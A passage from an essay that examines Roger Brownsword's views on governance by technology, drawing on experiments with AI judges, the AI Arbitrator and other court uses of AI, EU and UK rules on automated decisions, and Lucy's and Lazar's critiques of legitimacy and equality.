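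Whether rigidity is a fault depends on what people want from law. People who want only order should welcome a judge who ignores a defendant's charm, but those who also want justice may prefer one who notices when a rule produces a cruel result. The war crimes experiment does not show that the human judges were better, because favouring a sympathetic defendant can be either mercy or bias.

The models apply standards less rigidly than their treatment of rules might suggest. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable to 26 models and to human participants, and found that the models' answers generally tracked the human ones. Reasonableness is the kind of contested concept that Brownsword thought a predicting machine would leave to judges. The result narrows the gap he described between such machines and judges, although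 matching popular opinion does not justify a decision.

AI models did worse on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, averaging 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025). One of the judges who marked the papers said the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models are much stronger, so such errors will probably become rarer, but greater skill alone would not settle how far a judge should bend a rule for the sake of justice.

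Models are also biased, though not always in the same ways as people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that they were less prone than people to the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality influence the judgement of everything else. But they showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them.

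Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of legal argument could significantly influence every major model they tested, as Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports. A judge ought to respond to good arguments, but if a weak case can win because it is better presented, people who can pay for skilled lawyers will keep their advantage, and automation will improve access to justice less than its supporters hope.

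### Courts and arbitrators that use AI

The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) has gone further than most public courts. Its AI Arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents, and only if both parties agree to use it. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. According to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the software summarises the claims and evidence for the parties to correct, analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then makes any necessary revisions and issues the final award. The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. This raises Brownsword's question about *Loomis* again, more strongly, because the AI Arbitrator drafts a whole decision, whereas COMPAS gave the judge only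 a score.

Courts have been more cautious. Estonia has a semi-automated procedure for civil claims of up to €8,000, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), but in March 2026 its courts were using AI mainly for support tasks such as transcription and translation. A court in Frankfurt has tested a system, Frauke, on air passengers' compensation claims. News Arena India reports that Frauke drafts text from earlier rulings and that the judges assemble the final judgment after making their decision. The United Arab Emirates has launched an AI platform for its courts but leaves decisions to judges, and Singapore does not use AI to decide cases or predict their outcome, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

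A Canadian case shows the risk of too little human involvement. In *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because the key authorities it cited did not exist. An AI tool had invented them. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. The law firm BLG (2026) summarises the standard as AI may assist the decision-maker but never replace one. The Wisconsin court set much the same limit ten years earlier, but the Quebec court enforced it by setting aside the award.

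### Order, democracy and justice

At the end of his 2024 article, Brownsword thinks that if governance by technology is good for order but less satisfactory for democracy or justice, some communities might accept that tradeoff, while others will persist with imperfect law. He would not let any community give up the foundational conditions, whatever it gained in return.

The experiments support Brownsword on justice, since the models that apply rules most consistently also ignore hard cases. Westways and Robodebt differ in democratic control. The golfers at Westways voted on their cameras and could vote again. In Robodebt, Australian officials used software to apply a test for debts that Parliament had never approved, and for four years they sent people demands for money based on it.

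Robodebt also gives reason to doubt that technology can be relied on to maintain order, since order depends on known rules as well as consistency. The Australian software applied its rule consistently, but that rule was not the law.

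## What is lost when technology governs, and who should decide?

People want better results than law gives them, but they also want to be governed by other people. Brownsword thinks these wishes conflict, because the technologies that address discontent most directly do so by removing humans and rules. He told Peruzzo and colleagues that people will be discontented whichever way they go.

### Reasons and a human hearing

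One of Brownsword's examples is an algorithm that refuses bail to a defendant it classes as high risk, and the defendant cannot find out why. Poor defendants already suffer because they cannot afford the bond. Brownsword suspects that an apparently neutral algorithm would reproduce this pattern because its variables would reflect past practice. Automation would then add the lack of an explanation to the disadvantage that poor defendants already face.

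People in common law countries expect judges to give reasons. Brownsword doubts that describing how an algorithm works would meet this expectation, and thinks that disclosing the algorithm itself would hardly help. He asks, but does not answer, whether it would be enough to add a second AI that writes the kind of judgment a human might have written.

A second AI that gave reasons for the first one's decisions would help in one respect, because an appeal court could overturn a decision if the stated reasons were bad in law. But the defendant wants to know why the first machine refused bail, and the second might give respectable reasons that played no part in the refusal. Human judges rationalise too, but a judge who cannot find good reasons for a decision can still change it. The first machine's decision would stand unless the designers had made it depend on the second machine's reasons.

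European law already requires more than a plausible explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula was not enough.

Brownsword told Peruzzo and colleagues that law is inefficient and open to corruption, but that anyone who reaches court gets a hearing before a fellow human. Even a well-explained automated decision would lack this. He suspects that people will give up a human hearing in some cases for efficiency and "a kind of justice". He also thinks that the language of human relations is changing to suit machines. In his view, trusting people means judging their character good enough that no guarantee is needed, but those who speak of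 trusting AI usually mean only that it is safe or reliable.

### When only the right act is possible

Technological management raises a different problem, Brownsword argues, because people who can do only what is required are not acting freely and can take neither responsibility nor credit for what they do. At Westways, considerate members and vandals now both keep their carts off the greens, so nobody can tell them apart.

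Lucy, in *The Death of Law*, extends Brownsword's point that agency needs practice, and fears that it may "wither and die" if technological management becomes widespread. People learn by making mistakes, so they need opportunities to make them. But Lucy admits that cars that cannot speed look like an improvement, and that people may have their own good reasons for doing what they cannot avoid doing. A driver in such a car also has plenty of other decisions to make. The argument is therefore weak against any single device, but much stronger against a society full of them. Such a society would be an extremely serious matter in Brownsword's scheme, because room for agency is one of the foundational conditions.

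People would also lose the chance to disobey in public. In the political philosophy essay *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city where most residents spend most of their time and where software makes it impossible to break the designers' rules. Nobody can steal or commit assault, and language models block forbidden messages.

Lazar argues that law has two "accidental virtues" that Pre-Emptopolis lacks. Lawmakers have to publish their rules, because people cannot follow rules they do not know. People can also break a rule openly and invite others to join them, because law works through their choices. The designers of Pre-Emptopolis need not publish anything, and could even set different rules for each resident. Brownsword mentions the loss of conscientious objection, but Lazar thinks civil disobedience matters more because it can get a rule changed, while an objector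 may want only to be excused from it.

In his diagnosis of discontent with law, Brownsword blames much of law's underperformance on people's freedom to break rules. On Lazar's account, that freedom is also a check on those who govern, so a technology that removes it also removes the check.

### What "human-centric" means

The usual response to these worries is to insist that AI be "human-centric", a term favoured by the expert group that advised the European Union before it drafted its AI Act. Brownsword finds the term puzzling, since much of the point of AI is to take humans out of the process. It might mean that AI must not injure or degrade people, must serve human purposes, must respect human rights, or must leave humans in control and with the final word.

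The meanings of human-centricity can conflict. A fully automated small-claims court that was cheap, accurate and fair might serve human purposes well, but no human would make the final decision. Brownsword expects a body of case law to develop in places that treat human-centricity as a fundamental value. Elsewhere, officials may treat it only as a preference to weigh against others when they consider whether a use of technology is socially acceptable.

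He also argues that the idea should rest on something more basic than human rights, which differ between communities. In his view, AI must not damage the foundational conditions, whatever a community has agreed to.

Brownsword applies this argument to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of May 2024, whose main purpose is to ensure that activities involving AI are fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He considers it a missed opportunity because it does not distinguish human rights from the conditions that make them possible. He would have required AI to be consistent with both, and provided remedies for breaches of either. As things stand, people who fear that AI threatens human existence may have to base their case on privacy or data protection, much as the Swiss women had to present a complaint about the climate as one about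 private life. He also criticises the convention for treating trust in AI as only a matter of reliability.

His wording would let such claimants say what really worries them. But it would not specify how probable a catastrophe must be to count as a breach, which is likely to be the main point in dispute.

### The changing limits on automated decisions

The best-known legal protection for human decision-making is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

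In December 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted the article broadly, ruling that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily. The ruling partly closes the gap that the Dutch benefits scandal exposed, where officials made the final decisions.

Legislators have been moving the other way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

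Britain has gone further by allowing organisations to make most significant decisions by machine, under a part of its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. Organisations must tell the people affected and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, the human role has moved from making the decision to reviewing it on request, which helps only people who know they can ask and have the time.

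The European red line may therefore not last as long as Brownsword thought it might. He also expected people to keep renegotiating such lines, and that prediction has held up better.

### Do people accept AI judges?

In 2024 Brownsword suggested that, for some time, the limits on governance by technology might depend largely on what people trust machines to do reliably. He thought human-centricity might become a real constraint only once machines were much more capable. Machines now are much more capable, so we can begin to test the idea.

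In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments, with 1,822 participants in total, who considered court cases with either a human or an algorithmic judge. Participants recognised that the algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted the human judge more and were more willing to go to court before a human. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases.

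Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, examined the reasons for this preference. Their two experiments varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the parties had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. People generally rated the human procedure as fairer, but a hearing and an interpretable decision narrowed the gap, and in some conditions the AI court seemed no less fair. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than doubts about whether the parties could have their say.

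That last finding supports Brownsword. If people prefer human judges mainly because they expect them to be more accurate and thorough, the preference should weaken as machines improve. But participants were judging imaginary cases, when few people had used a capable language model. Someone facing prison might value a human hearing more than they did.

Most of the courts described earlier leave decisions to humans, even though models applied rules more consistently than judges did in several experiments. This could mean that courts already treat human-centricity as a constraint. It could also reflect doubts about the models' performance, given their rigidity and the invented legal authorities.

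The history of Article 22 counts more clearly against Brownsword's suggestion. A similar provision appeared in the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, long before machines could do much of a judge's work, and neither version makes an exception for accurate decisions. So lawmakers were protecting human involvement, at least partly for its own sake, when machines were weak, and Britain relaxed that protection as machines improved. Brownsword's suggestion fits the experiments fairly well, but the law has so far developed in nearly the opposite order.

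### Equal rules and inventive judges

Lucy thinks Brownsword undervalues what traditional law already does. He was reviewing Brownsword's 2019 and 2020 books, not the one on discontent, but his objection is relevant to any comparison between law and technology.

The first part concerns equality, which Lucy says Brownsword "almost completely missed". Under feudal law, a person's rights and duties depended on whether he was, for example, an earl, a serf, a clergyman or a Jew. Modern law applies the same general rules to everyone and deliberately ignores most of what makes people different. In *The Death of Law*, Lucy gives the example of a driver who causes a crash while ill with flu and going through a divorce. An English court will ask only whether the driving was reasonably competent. Lucy fears that AI could replace general rules with instructions tailored to each person and situation,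 and he imagines future protesters calling this "Feudalism 2.0".

But the danger comes from personalisation, and not all governance by technology is personalised. A speed limiter can treat every driver alike. AI models that ignore a defendant's charm come closer to Lucy's ideal than the judges who responded to it. General rules also don't make people fully equal when only some can afford to go to court, as Brownsword's complaint about access to justice shows. Lucy's point is strongest against systems such as Pre-Emptopolis, where residents might not know that their neighbours live under different rules.

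The second part concerns law's creative power, which Lucy says Brownsword noted but underplayed. Judges can extend old doctrines to new situations and sometimes develop new doctrines. In Lucy's imagined future, some courts must decide who is liable for accidents involving autonomous vehicles. They begin with an analogy to liability for animals and over a decade develop a general principle of no-fault liability. Courts elsewhere, tired of waiting for their legislatures, then adopt it.

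Technological management could weaken this power by preventing the disputes from which judges develop the law. But litigation was already shrinking for other reasons. The proportion of civil cases in American federal courts that ended in a trial fell from 15.2% in 1940 to 1.8% in 2002, according to figures that Lucy cites. Judicial creativity also causes discontent, because it makes the law less predictable and because, as Lucy acknowledges, some people think that only legislatures should make law. His defence therefore shows that something valuable is at risk, but not that everyone discontented with law would miss it.

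### Who has the right to govern?

Lazar raises a more basic objection, mainly in response to *Rethinking Law, Regulation and Technology* (2022), in which Brownsword asked how far ideals such as legality and the Rule of Law could be adapted to governance by technology. Lazar thinks this is the wrong starting point, because those ideals were designed for one method of governing and are only one way of expressing deeper values, which he identifies as individual liberty, equality in people's relations with one another, and collective self-determination.

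On this view, governing power must be used for justified aims, through legitimate procedures, and by those with the right to use it. That right must come from democratic authorisation by the people they govern. Lazar's example of a body that lacks this right is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but it exists because Facebook decided to create it.

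Lazar reports Brownsword's view that the concept of legal authority would be redundant in Pre-Emptopolis, and agrees, since nobody needs a duty to obey rules that cannot be broken. But residents could still ask what gives the designers the right to choose the rules. Brownsword concludes in his book on respect for the law that the question of respect no longer arises under government by machines, but the same question about authority would remain there too.

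Brownsword replied in 2025 that the earlier book had adopted a state-centred view of law only for the sake of argument. He said his more recent focus on governance brings his position "very close" to Lazar's.

Lazar and Brownsword have similar starting points but differ more on the standard. Lazar holds that democratic authorisation is necessary everywhere. Brownsword's only universal requirements are the foundational conditions, and he leaves other values to each community. A community that did not value democracy could apparently let machines govern it without breaching his scheme, unless its members lost so much control over their lives that they no longer had room for agency.

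### Minorities and platforms

Brownsword thinks each community should choose its own mix of humans and machines. He told Peruzzo and colleagues that some might keep human government even if it was inefficient and unfair, and that there would be many intermediate arrangements. This respects differences between communities but does little for people who disagree with their own community's choice. The people he had asked about the two coasts were evenly divided. If a real community were too, a vote would leave nearly half its members under a form of government they did not want.

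In the interview he considered dissenters in a different case, a community that bans biological enhancement. He said those who could afford it would no doubt travel somewhere that allowed it. That is a poor solution for anyone without money. It is also less useful to people who object to a form of government, because avoiding automated courts would mean emigrating, not just going abroad temporarily for a procedure.

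A right to choose a human decision-maker would protect some dissenters while still letting the majority use machines. The American Arbitration Association's AI system works somewhat like this, since it takes a case only if both parties agree. The same approach rarely suits technological management, because drivers who opted out of a speed limiter, for example, would again endanger everyone else. Here the minority has to rely on being able to reopen the decision, so a community would need to keep its debates and elections outside the system's control.

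Private companies pose a harder problem, because they often make the choice before any community has considered it. Lucy points out that carmakers could impose speed limits through design without involving a legislature. A social media company can change what billions of people see. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, endorses Lazar's view that such design choices are a form of governance and must meet the standards of just governance.

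Lazar extends the argument to AI companies, which train their models to refuse certain requests and so limit what users can do. Anthropic's first set of principles for its model Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The principles overlapped and had no order of priority, which left much of their interpretation to the model. Lazar thinks better principles would not solve the problem, because the company would still have chosen them without authority from the people they affect.

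He also says that a law can leave a question open, whereas a platform's designers have to decide what each user can do and whose posts others will see first. If that is right, platforms may increase the discontent that comes from plurality, since people with different values will have more decisions to disagree about.

Brownsword told Peruzzo and colleagues that these companies "call the shots", helped by their expertise and by intellectual property law, and he doubted that governments could constrain private enterprise in a competitive global economy. This is a serious difficulty for his answer, because a community cannot choose its mix of humans and machines if it does not control the machines. It is also unclear which community should choose for a platform with users in almost every country. Under Lazar's principle, the users would decide, but they have no shared democratic institutions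 for doing so.
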